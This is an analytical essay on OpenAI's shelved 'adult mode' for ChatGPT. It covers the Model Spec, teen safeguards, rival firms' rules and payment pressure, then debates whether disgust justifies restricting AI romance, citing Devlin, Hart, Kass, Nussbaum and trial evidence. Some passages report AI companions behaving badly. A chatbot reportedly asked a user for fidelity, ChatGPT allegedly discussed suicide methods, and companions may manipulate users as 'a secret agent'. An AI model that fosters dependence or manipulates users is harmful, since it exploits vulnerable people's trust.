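### The promise of October 2025

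OpenAI had been loosening its rules on sexual content for some time. In May 2024 it published the first Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and many users and developers responded by asking for a "grown-up mode". Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes an early 2025 version in which "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Other erotica counted as "sensitive", so the models could produce it in some contexts but not simply because a user wanted it.

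Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first seemed glad to keep sex out of ChatGPT. In August 2025 the podcaster Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, and he said ChatGPT did not yet have a sexbot avatar. Two months later he wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out and wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

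The announcement also covered other freedoms for adults, but most of the reaction was about sex. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust the age gate. Altman said the erotica point had drawn far more reaction than he expected, and added, "We are not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune (2025)). He also promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. His remark about moral police addresses objections to adults having erotica, but not Cuban's concern about children.

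### Two delays and a halt

OpenAI missed the December date. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, moved the launch to early 2026, as Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports. Android Authority reports that the company postponed it again in early March, saying it had higher priorities.

On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature, which staff called "Citron mode" (Engadget, *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold" (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI said it would first conduct long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) says the company lacked hard data on those effects.

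OpenAI did not rule out releasing the feature later. In September 2026 it still had no launch date, and the old limits still applied to users who asked for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The feature does not appear to have launched by early December.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has publicly cited other priorities and the need for research as its reasons for shelving adult mode. The other reported reasons come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. These people may have known only part of the discussion or wanted their own objection to look decisive.

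OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode because they feared that erotic conversations would create unhealthy attachments, and one warned that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, including one from Adam Raine's family, who allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

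Raine's case is a poor guide to the risks of erotica, because the allegation does not depend on sex. The advisers' argument counts against an adult mode in particular only if sexual conversation deepens users' attachment or makes the chatbot worse at responding to distress. Both are plausible, but OpenAI said it needed more research. The adviser's phrase is partly mocking, though the fear behind it seems sincere.

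Errors in age prediction gave OpenAI another reason to wait. The Next Web puts the error rate in internal tests at about 10 per cent. The Decoder reports that the system mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week could have reached the adult version.

This is a serious problem for a feature that relies on prediction, but Altman had promised erotica to *verified* adults, and OpenAI could have avoided most of the problem by asking everyone who wanted it for an identity document. Prediction errors therefore explain a delay better than an indefinite halt. OpenAI may have doubted that enough adults would attach their legal names to an interest in erotica. If so, stigma would have made the feature less profitable even if no one at the company disapproved of erotica.

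Engineers also found the model hard to train. OpenAI had taught its models to avoid sexual content, and when the team added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. The problem is mainly technical, but the decision that such scenes are unacceptable in fiction rests partly on disgust and partly on obscenity law. Other companies sell erotic chatbots, so the problem can be solved well enough to sell a product, though perhaps not well enough for one as prominent as ChatGPT.

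Some staff questioned whether the feature served OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Distaste could easily be part of this objection. An engineer might raise it because they think erotica is beneath the company, or because they have calculated that the effort would do more good elsewhere. ChatGPT also writes party invitations and gives fantasy football advice, which do little for humanity either, so the objection seems to be about more than usefulness.

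Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people familiar with the matter. The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive. An investor who feels no disgust can still make this argument, because it depends only on customers, journalists or politicians feeling some. The risk exists because many people disapprove of sexual chatbots, though some of it would come from fear of a scandal involving children.

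A possible stock market listing could have made investors more cautious. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for one, and in the week of the halt the company listed the lawsuits over deaths among its main risks in a financial document for investors. But The Next Web's account does not mention a listing as a cause, so the link is only an inference.

OpenAI's claim to have other priorities is credible. It closed its video generator, Sora, in the same week, so it was not singling out sex. Investors also reportedly wanted it to combine ChatGPT with coding tools in a "super app" for business. However, a low priority usually just delays a launch, and does not require research into emotional attachment first.

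The advisers alone do not seem to have stopped the project, since The Decoder indicates that they opposed it before staff and investors raised concerns. Most likely, OpenAI shelved the feature because it offered modest revenue and created several problems at once. Distaste probably contributed through the company's reputation and perhaps through its staff, but the legal risk after eight lawsuits could have been enough without it.

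On 13 February OpenAI had also retired GPT-4o, a product that was not explicitly sexual but was the model behind many users' companions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe this as the retirement of an older model, so it is weak evidence of concern about attachment. Still, users with affectionate companions lost something that spring, as did those who wanted erotica.

### How a policy becomes a chatbot's reply

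A chief executive cannot change what a chatbot will write just by announcing a new policy. On the day of the Financial Times report, OpenAI happened to publish *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the company turns policies into model behaviour. It describes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how the models actually behave.

The Model Spec of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) published two weeks after Altman's promise, states that "The assistant should not generate erotica", except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. If an adult asks ChatGPT for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, a request the Spec uses as an example, the model should decline to be explicit but still write a story with sexual tension. A note beside the rule says that OpenAI was exploring how to let users generate erotica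 "in age-appropriate contexts".

OpenAI then trains the model to follow the rule. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a method, introduced with GPT-5, that trains the model to give as helpful an answer as the limits allow instead of simply refusing. The non-explicit train story is one such answer. Training is imperfect because a model may generalize wrongly from its examples or receive requests they did not cover, so one user may get a more explicit story than another.

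OpenAI (2025) describes software that monitors conversations separately from the model. Its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and its router sends conversations showing acute distress to a model better able to handle them. OpenAI's description of the classifiers focuses on child abuse material, but a similar filter could stop an explicit story after the model had begun to write it.

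ChatGPT also estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies a teenage or an adult version by default. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults get instructions that balance safety with "user autonomy", while teenagers get extra limits and encouragement to seek support offline. In OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, safe search hides explicit links from teenagers, but some adults can turn it off. The company is thus willing to help some adults reach explicit material that its own model will not write.

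OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and the October 2025 Spec put the rule on erotica at the "system" level, where neither users nor outside developers can override it. OpenAI says that such rules mostly prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking or the undermining of its control over the model. A love scene between adults fits none of these categories well. The rule is easier to explain by another of the Spec's goals, to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which gives the company a reason to avoid content that the public or its business partners would not tolerate.

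By contrast, the same Spec put its rule on emotional dependence at the higher "root" level, which no instruction can override. On paper, at least, OpenAI therefore treats dependence as more serious than erotica. Under the rule, the model should respect users' ties to other people and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the chatbot as a companion. OpenAI could permit erotica for verified adults by changing a setting, while still forbidding the model to act like a jealous partner.

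### The current rules for adults

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", the sexualisation of children, and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". They contain no general ban on sexual content for adults and do not mention romance. An adult who asks for an ordinary sex scene therefore breaks no listed rule, although the model may decline to write it.

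Users have noticed the mismatch between the two sets of rules. One complained on the company's forum, in a post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content again, despite Altman's promise. A chatbot is not a reliable source on its maker's plans, but the user had a point about the mismatch.

OpenAI replaced the Spec's text again on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm and faithfulness to human intent, and does not present the update as a new policy on sex. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". None of the headings in his list of important changes is about sexual content. Adults who want romance without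 explicit sex can probably still ask for it, as they could a year earlier, from a model trained not to encourage reliance.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has been much more specific about teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay". The first of OpenAI's four commitments behind these principles was to put teenagers' safety ahead of any conflicting goals.

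On 18 August 2026 OpenAI went further and launched ChatGPT for Teens. The company automatically enrols users it judges to be under 18, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the teenage version may not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It also has stricter limits on self-harm, eating disorders and explicit material, and a mode that guides pupils towards answers instead of supplying them. Parents who link their accounts can block access at set times and receive alerts about some dangers, but cannot read the conversations.

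OpenAI removed more than sex and romance, because the ban on implied feelings also stops a chatbot from telling a lonely boy that it cares about him as a friend. The company may also have been preparing for Adam's Law, to which California legislators added a ban on simulated romance that same month.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the launch shows OpenAI can stop its chatbot from pretending to have feelings when it talks to teenagers, so it could do the same for adults but chooses not to because the pretence is profitable. This argument for restricting adults relies entirely on harm. But it assumes that what is bad for a 14-year-old is also bad for an adult, who may know that the affection is simulated and want it anyway.

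Common Sense Media tested the teenage version and published its findings on 7 October. It called the product an "unacceptable risk" and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, that it will not act like the child's friend, and that it will help with learning instead of just doing homework. He says that in all three respects it behaved much like the previous ChatGPT (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

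Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws, so it has an interest in finding faults, but it had also worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure. Its result is what one would expect if OpenAI had changed its written rules faster than its models' behaviour. The result also gives some support to the decision to shelve the adult mode, because a company that could not reliably stop its chatbot from acting like a friend to teenagers had reason to doubt that it could control an erotic one.

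### What rival companies allow

Microsoft took the opposite position to Altman within days of his announcement. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, said simulated erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide" and that other companies would build it, CNBC reported in October 2025. He called the move towards sexualised avatars dangerous. Suleyman had argued that summer that AI that merely seems conscious would harm people, because they would become attached to it and campaign for its rights. That argument applies to affectionate chatbots as well as erotic ones, and is consistent with Copilot's ban on virtual girlfriends and boyfriends.

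Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 barred sexually explicit content, including erotic chat, even though the company required users of its Claude app to be at least 18. The policy gave no reason for the ban. Since the app officially excluded minors and the policy cited no harm, the ban may have been motivated by disgust. There are other possible reasons, because Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses and may have doubted that all its users were really adults. The policy did not bar romance as such, which left room for relationships like Vera's.

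Google is more open about considering people's sensibilities. Its guidelines for the Gemini app aim to avoid outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offense", and content can offend people without harming anyone. In 2025 the guidelines barred Gemini from generating pornography or erotic content, a rule that could be based on either harm or offence.

Elon Musk's company xAI chose to sell sexualised chatbot features that the others refused to build. In July 2025 it added companions to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, an anime-style young woman who flirted with users and appeared in lingerie once they had built up enough of a relationship with her. Under an early version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, since replaced, customers were free to use the service as they saw fit "so long as you use it to be a good human". The policy specifically prohibited sexualising or exploiting children.

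| Company | Explicit sexual text for adults | Romance with adults | Date of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users not barred from seeking it; model told to avoid it | Not barred; model told not to foster reliance | October 2025 (model), November 2026 (users) |
| Anthropic | Barred | Not specifically barred | September 2025 |
| Google | Barred in the Gemini app | Not specifically barred | 2025 |
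| Microsoft | Refuses to offer it | Copilot users may not create virtual partners | Late 2025 |
| xAI | Offered through companions | Offered through companions | July 2025 |

These companies worked under the same American laws and had broadly similar technology, but their rules differ, partly because they have different customers. Microsoft and Anthropic depend heavily on business customers, while xAI was trying to attract individual subscribers to a less popular chatbot. The views of the people in charge probably matter too. Suleyman and Musk seem to hold very different opinions about what AI should be for, and neither needed a public body's approval to act on them.

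### App stores and payment firms

An AI company that wants to offer erotica must also satisfy the firms that distribute its app and process its payments. Apple's review guidelines have for years barred apps with "overtly sexual or pornographic material", defined to include explicit descriptions, so the ban can cover text. The same guidelines reject content that is "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy", grounds that would rarely appear so openly in a law. Google's Play store bars apps with content meant to be sexually gratifying.

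A developer can avoid these rules by offering explicit content only on a website, but loses customers who expect an app. Apple has also enforced its rules unevenly. When xAI released Ani, Grok was rated for ages 12 and over in the App Store. It is therefore doubtful that Apple's rules alone would have stopped OpenAI, and press accounts of the shelved adult mode do not mention pressure from Apple or Google.

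MiniMax's withdrawal of Glow from Chinese app stores is a clearer case of a companion app being removed over sexual content. But those stores were subject to state rules on pornography, so the case does not show what a store would do if the decision were entirely its own.

Card companies have more power over adult businesses, because websites need them too. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020 after a newspaper column described videos of child abuse and rape on the site. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games after an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, complained to payment firms about games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which owns Steam, said payment intermediaries had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand, including sales of products that are "patently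 offensive" and lack serious artistic value. Mastercard denied that it had required restrictions on lawful games.

Pressure from payment companies has reached AI images. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, lost its card processor in May 2025 because it would not remove legal adult content. AI images can depict real people who never consented. A text conversation with a fictional AI companion has no such victim, so a card company would have less reason to fear a lawsuit over it.

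There appears to be no recorded case of a card company forcing the developer of a text-based companion to remove romance or erotic role-play. Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika has been linked to a regulator and to investors, not to a card company. The risk presumably influences developers, because their contracts contain the same clauses as those of other adult businesses, but the evidence comes from videos, games and images.

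If payment firms do affect companions, they probably do so mostly because developers anticipate their objections. A developer who has read a clause about brand damage can leave out erotic role-play before launch, without a complaint, a warning or a public explanation. Adults would then go without the feature even if nobody at a bank had considered it.

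## Whether disgust is a good reason for a rule

Companies can leave out erotica because they expect other people to be disgusted, and they don't have to justify that choice to anyone. But a legislature that restricts adults owes them a reason. Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether disgust can be that reason, and their best-known debate was about sex between men.

### Devlin and Hart

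In 1957 a British government committee led by John Wolfenden recommended that private sex between consenting men no longer be a crime. It reasoned that some private immorality was "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, a judge, supported the reform but rejected this reasoning, according to Lee's *Radio, The Listener and The Times*.

Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, argued that shared ideas about right and wrong hold a society together, so it may defend them by law just as it defends its government against treason. Marriage was one of his main examples. He also saw no fixed limit to what the law might restrict. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, he argued, but if half the population did so, it would be a different sort of society.

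Devlin thought it wrong to legislate from disgust alone, but he saw disgust that was deeply felt and not manufactured as a sign that a practice was nearing the limits of toleration. In his view, lawmakers still had to deliberately judge that the practice injured society. He took society's moral judgement to be what twelve randomly chosen jurors would agree on after discussion. He also advised legislators to respect privacy where possible and to act slowly on new moral questions, because indignation may fade within a generation and leave a law that is hard to repeal.

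Under these conditions, Devlin's argument gives little support to a ban on AI romance. In the Morning Consult poll, 24 per cent of voters thought it acceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots. If twelve voters were drawn at random, the chance that none of them held this view would be about 4 per cent (0.76 to the power of 12). Discussion might persuade those who did hold it, but discussion did not produce agreement in Meta's exercise. AI romance is also new and mostly private. Devlin's point about drunkenness is more useful to opponents, because they can argue that a country where half of adults had AI partners instead of human ones would have changed profoundly. But that is a forecast, and only about 2 per cent of American adults online currently report even a romantic chat with AI.

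H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied to Devlin in a radio talk in July 1959. He had known the codebreaker Alan Turing, who killed himself after a conviction under the law that Wolfenden's committee wanted to change. Under Hart's test, which Lee quotes, legislators should ask whether popular morality rests on "ignorance, superstition, or misunderstanding", and whether they understand the misery that punishment causes.

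In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart distinguished "positive morality", the morality a society accepts, from "critical morality", the principles people use to judge it. A poll on AI romance can establish only what the positive morality is. Hart also argued that legal coercion is objectionable in itself, so its supporters must show that some good outweighs it. He thought Devlin had offered no evidence that private sexual conduct endangers a society, and that a society can survive a change in its morals just as a country can survive a peaceful amendment to its constitution.

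Hart accepted some paternalistic laws, which protect adults from themselves, such as restrictions on drugs, because people can choose under pressure or without understanding the consequences. Feinberg's *Unswept debris from the Hart-Devlin debate* defines legal moralism differently, as the view that the state may sometimes prohibit acts for being inherently immoral, even if they harm and offend nobody who has not consented. If there were evidence that some chatbots make adults dependent, a paternalist could support a rule against those chatbots. A rule against loving a machine on the grounds that such love is degrading would be legal moralism, which Hart rejected.

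### Kass and Nussbaum

The bioethicist Leon Kass gave disgust more authority than Devlin had. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) called for a ban on human cloning. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people can't fully explain by reasoning. He argued that nobody thinks less of a person's horror at father-daughter incest because the person can't fully justify it. He therefore treated widespread horror as initial evidence that something is wrong, and held that those who call it superstition have to prove their case.

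Opponents of AI romance could also adopt the essay's account of sex. Kass argues that people feel erotic desire only because they have bodies, and that this desire draws them towards another mortal creature and towards the children who will replace them both. An AI partner has no body, does not age and cannot have children. Someone who calls AI romance "unnatural" may mean that it imitates love without serving love's purpose. But the same reasoning would count against contraception and lifelong celibacy, and few legislators would now restrict either.

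Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, replied in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies* (2004) that Kass had chosen easy examples. Most of the acts he lists, such as rape, murder and incest with a daughter, harm someone who has not consented or cannot consent, so nobody needs disgust to know that they are wrong. People have also felt repugnance at Jews, mixed-race couples and disabled people in public places. Kass must either defend those reactions or offer a test that separates wise repugnance from foolish repugnance, and then the test, rather than the repugnance, would justify the law. People also fail to feel disgust at some real dangers. Racism and greed damage societies, yet in many times and places people have found them unremarkable or even admirable.

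Nussbaum relies on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, who distinguished disgust from the sense of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, but they refuse even a sterilised cockroach. People who say they would oppose an AI companion even if it were proved safe resemble those who refuse the cockroach.

She explains disgust as a wish not to be an animal, which people project onto groups they then regard as dirty. This explanation fits AI romance poorly because a chatbot has no animal body. People could instead project their disgust onto the user, which would be consistent with the finding that people are more disgusted by men who use sexual technology than by women who do.

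Nussbaum has another objection, which applies whatever the source of the disgust. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Sanchez, she says that an angry person can point to a harm and persuade others to share the anger, whereas a disgusted person has no comparable reason to offer. She accepts disgust as a useful guide to physical danger when there is no time to investigate, as with milk that smells bad, but legislators considering AI companions do have that time.

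### People who cannot say why it is wrong

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues seemed to show that people condemn some acts without having a reason. They told participants about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Whenever a participant objected, the interviewer pointed to the detail in the story that answered the objection. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that 20 per cent of Haidt's participants approved at first and 32 per cent approved by the end. The other 68 per cent still condemned the act, and some said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that immediate revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards.

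Royzman and colleagues suspected that participants did not believe the story. When they asked 24 students how believable its details were, the students readily accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but tended not to believe that the sex would do no harm. Participants may have stopped mentioning harm because it was awkward to keep raising it with an interviewer who insisted that nobody was hurt, even if they still believed it. Others may have had a reason that did not depend on harm, such as a duty not to sleep with relatives. When the researchers allowed for both possibilities in a later study, they estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

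Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argued in 2014 that people automatically perceive a victim when they judge an act wrong, even if the act is supposed to be victimless. On this view, opponents of AI romance who talk about harm sincerely perceive it and aren't using it to disguise their disgust. But their sincerity doesn't make them right, since people once sincerely saw victims in blasphemy and masturbation too.

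If Haidt is right, a good safety record for AI companions would leave many opponents unmoved, but if his critics are right, it could change their minds, provided they believed it. Researchers could test this by giving one group of opponents only an assurance that a companion is safe and another a detailed account of a long trial. If opposition softened much more in the second group, disbelief would explain much of the opposition that looks unshakeable.

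### Four positions on AI intimacy

The best conservative case against AI romance starts from the demands of marriage. Spouses take on duties to each other and usually to children, and must live with someone whose needs they did not choose. A person who settles for an AI partner avoids these demands and is unavailable for others to marry, so widespread AI romance could hurt people who never use it. This argument is stronger than calling such romances "counterfeit", as *Secret Soulmates* does, because researchers could test it. So far they have not shown that AI partners replace human ones rather than attract people who would have been single anyway. The argument also applies to anyone who avoids marriage for work, religion or solitude, so a state that leaves those people alone would have to explain why it restricts chatbots.

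Kathleen Richardson, a British scholar of robot ethics, made the feminist case when she launched a campaign against sex robots in 2015. She argued that the makers of these robots copy the relationship between a prostitute and a client, in which only the client's wishes count. The harm would fall on women, not the machine, if men who get used to a partner who can't refuse come to expect the same from women. The argument also applies easily to a flirtatious chatbot such as xAI's Ani.

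Richardson's prediction about how men will treat women is plausible, but it needs evidence from men's behaviour. Her argument also has to account for the many women with AI boyfriends, who may learn to expect servility too but have less power to impose it. Her argument supports changing the product more than banning it, since a company could build a companion that sometimes says no. Feminists can make this argument without appealing to disgust, which Nussbaum thinks distracts from the harms of pornography and can even help perpetuate them.

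Neil McArthur of the University of Manitoba defends adults' freedom to choose AI partners. In SocPortal's *Love with AI*, he argues that human relationships also cause distress and illness, that many users also have human partners, and that people seek AI romance more to explore fantasies than to escape loneliness. An adult who accepts the risks of a bad marriage can surely accept those of a chatbot. McArthur still wants governments to hold developers responsible for harm and limit teenagers' access. But his claim that chatbots complement human relationships rather than replace them is too confident, because even if it is true of most users, it may not be true of the loneliest.

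Someone can accept everything McArthur says about adults and still object to the seller on consumer-protection grounds. In Neuroscience News' *When AI Becomes a Lover*, psychologist Daniel Shank compares a trusted AI partner to "a secret agent on the inside". The user thinks it is loyal, but it may serve people who want the user's money, data or vote. Because the conversations are private, outsiders would struggle to notice this. Shank admits it is unclear whether AI will disrupt human relationships on a wide scale.

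This last argument doesn't depend on disgust, and it applies equally to an AI friend or therapist. Of the four, it gives the best support for rules that cover adults, because it concerns something companies do. But attachment is hard to regulate. Users may become attached to a companion because it manipulates them or just because they enjoy talking to it, and a rule against dependence could cover both cases. Legislators could avoid this by naming specific conduct, such as a chatbot pleading with a user who tries to log off, or a company selling intimate messages.

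### The comparison with same-sex relationships

Researchers have described people with AI partners as closeted, and the hostility towards these relationships also resembles past hostility towards gay people. Critics have called both kinds of relationship unnatural and warned that they would weaken the family. Nussbaum notes that Devlin described gay men as "addicts" who would be of little use to society, and critics of AI romance also talk of addiction. American law has since become far less willing to accept disgust as a basis for excluding same-sex couples, according to *Disgust and the Problematic Politics of Similarity*, a review of one of Nussbaum's later books.

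The comparison is a good reason to distrust disgust, since people felt it just as strongly when they were wrong, but it does not show that they are wrong this time. Nussbaum's objection that Kass can't assume repugnance is wise also applies to defenders of AI romance, who can't assume it is foolish. Both sides need independent evidence about harm.

The two cases also differ greatly, because a law against same-sex relationships wrongs two people who love each other, while an AI romance involves one person and a company's product. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, assume that AI systems will have no interests or desires for the foreseeable future, and ask how the developer's presence as a third party changes what user and AI can owe each other. A company could change an AI partner overnight, charge the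 user a subscription for its affection or sell their conversations in a bankruptcy, but no company has such power over a same-sex couple. The claim of addiction is also better founded for chatbots, because their makers can profit from longer use and adjust the product to encourage it.

The company's role justifies rules for companies, but not contempt for users. Smallwood writes in *Back Talk* that Nussbaum recommends imagining other people as persons who pursue ends much like one's own. That advice applies fully to a woman who confides in a chatbot, though it can't settle what anyone owes the chatbot. The scale of persecution also differs. Gay men faced prison and blackmail, whereas people with AI partners mostly face ridicule and the loss of a service.

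### Whether disapproval tracks harm

If disgust were a reliable warning, the relationships that people find most repellent would also be the most harmful. Early research on the effects of companion chatbots has produced mixed results. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on loneliness and language models, summarises earlier studies in which the same users both benefited and suffered. One study identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use.

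Surveys like these can't show what the chatbot caused, because lonely people may be more likely to seek one out, but randomised trials can. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more, and those who most wanted social contact were more likely to see it that way.

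A null result from a trial this small is only mildly reassuring. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is substantial for three weeks of short chats, so a smaller benefit or harm could easily have been missed. Participants also chatted for only ten minutes a day, far less than many devoted users do.

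*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness on a four-point scale, and emotional dependence and problematic use on five-point scales.

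*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) gives the main results of the same trial. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whatever the type of conversation. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

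Neither trial compared romance with friendship. The personal conversations in the ChatGPT trial are the closest substitute, but a poor one, because people can discuss a bereavement or a bad day at work without any romance. Romance may carry more risk. A chatbot that plays a lover can ask for fidelity, as one did with Sewell Setzer, and users who become dependent on Replika often feel they must look after its needs. However, a close friendship with a chatbot could have the same effect, and some users credit an AI romance with keeping them alive.

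The evidence of harm does not match the pattern of public disapproval. People object to AI romance far more than to AI emotional support, but no trial has shown that romance does more damage. The warning signs so far concern heavy use, which people disapprove of much less readily than sex with a machine.

To test whether romance with an AI is more dangerous than friendship, researchers could recruit adults who already use a companion app, randomly offer some of them a friendly version and others a romantic one, and follow both groups for a year. They would need a third group that took a break from the app, and enough people to detect small differences. They should also record how much time participants spend with other people, since conservatives and consumer advocates both fear that users will lose that time. Without such a study, legislators who restrict romance for adults but allow friendship,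 on the ground that romance is more dangerous, are guessing about the risk.
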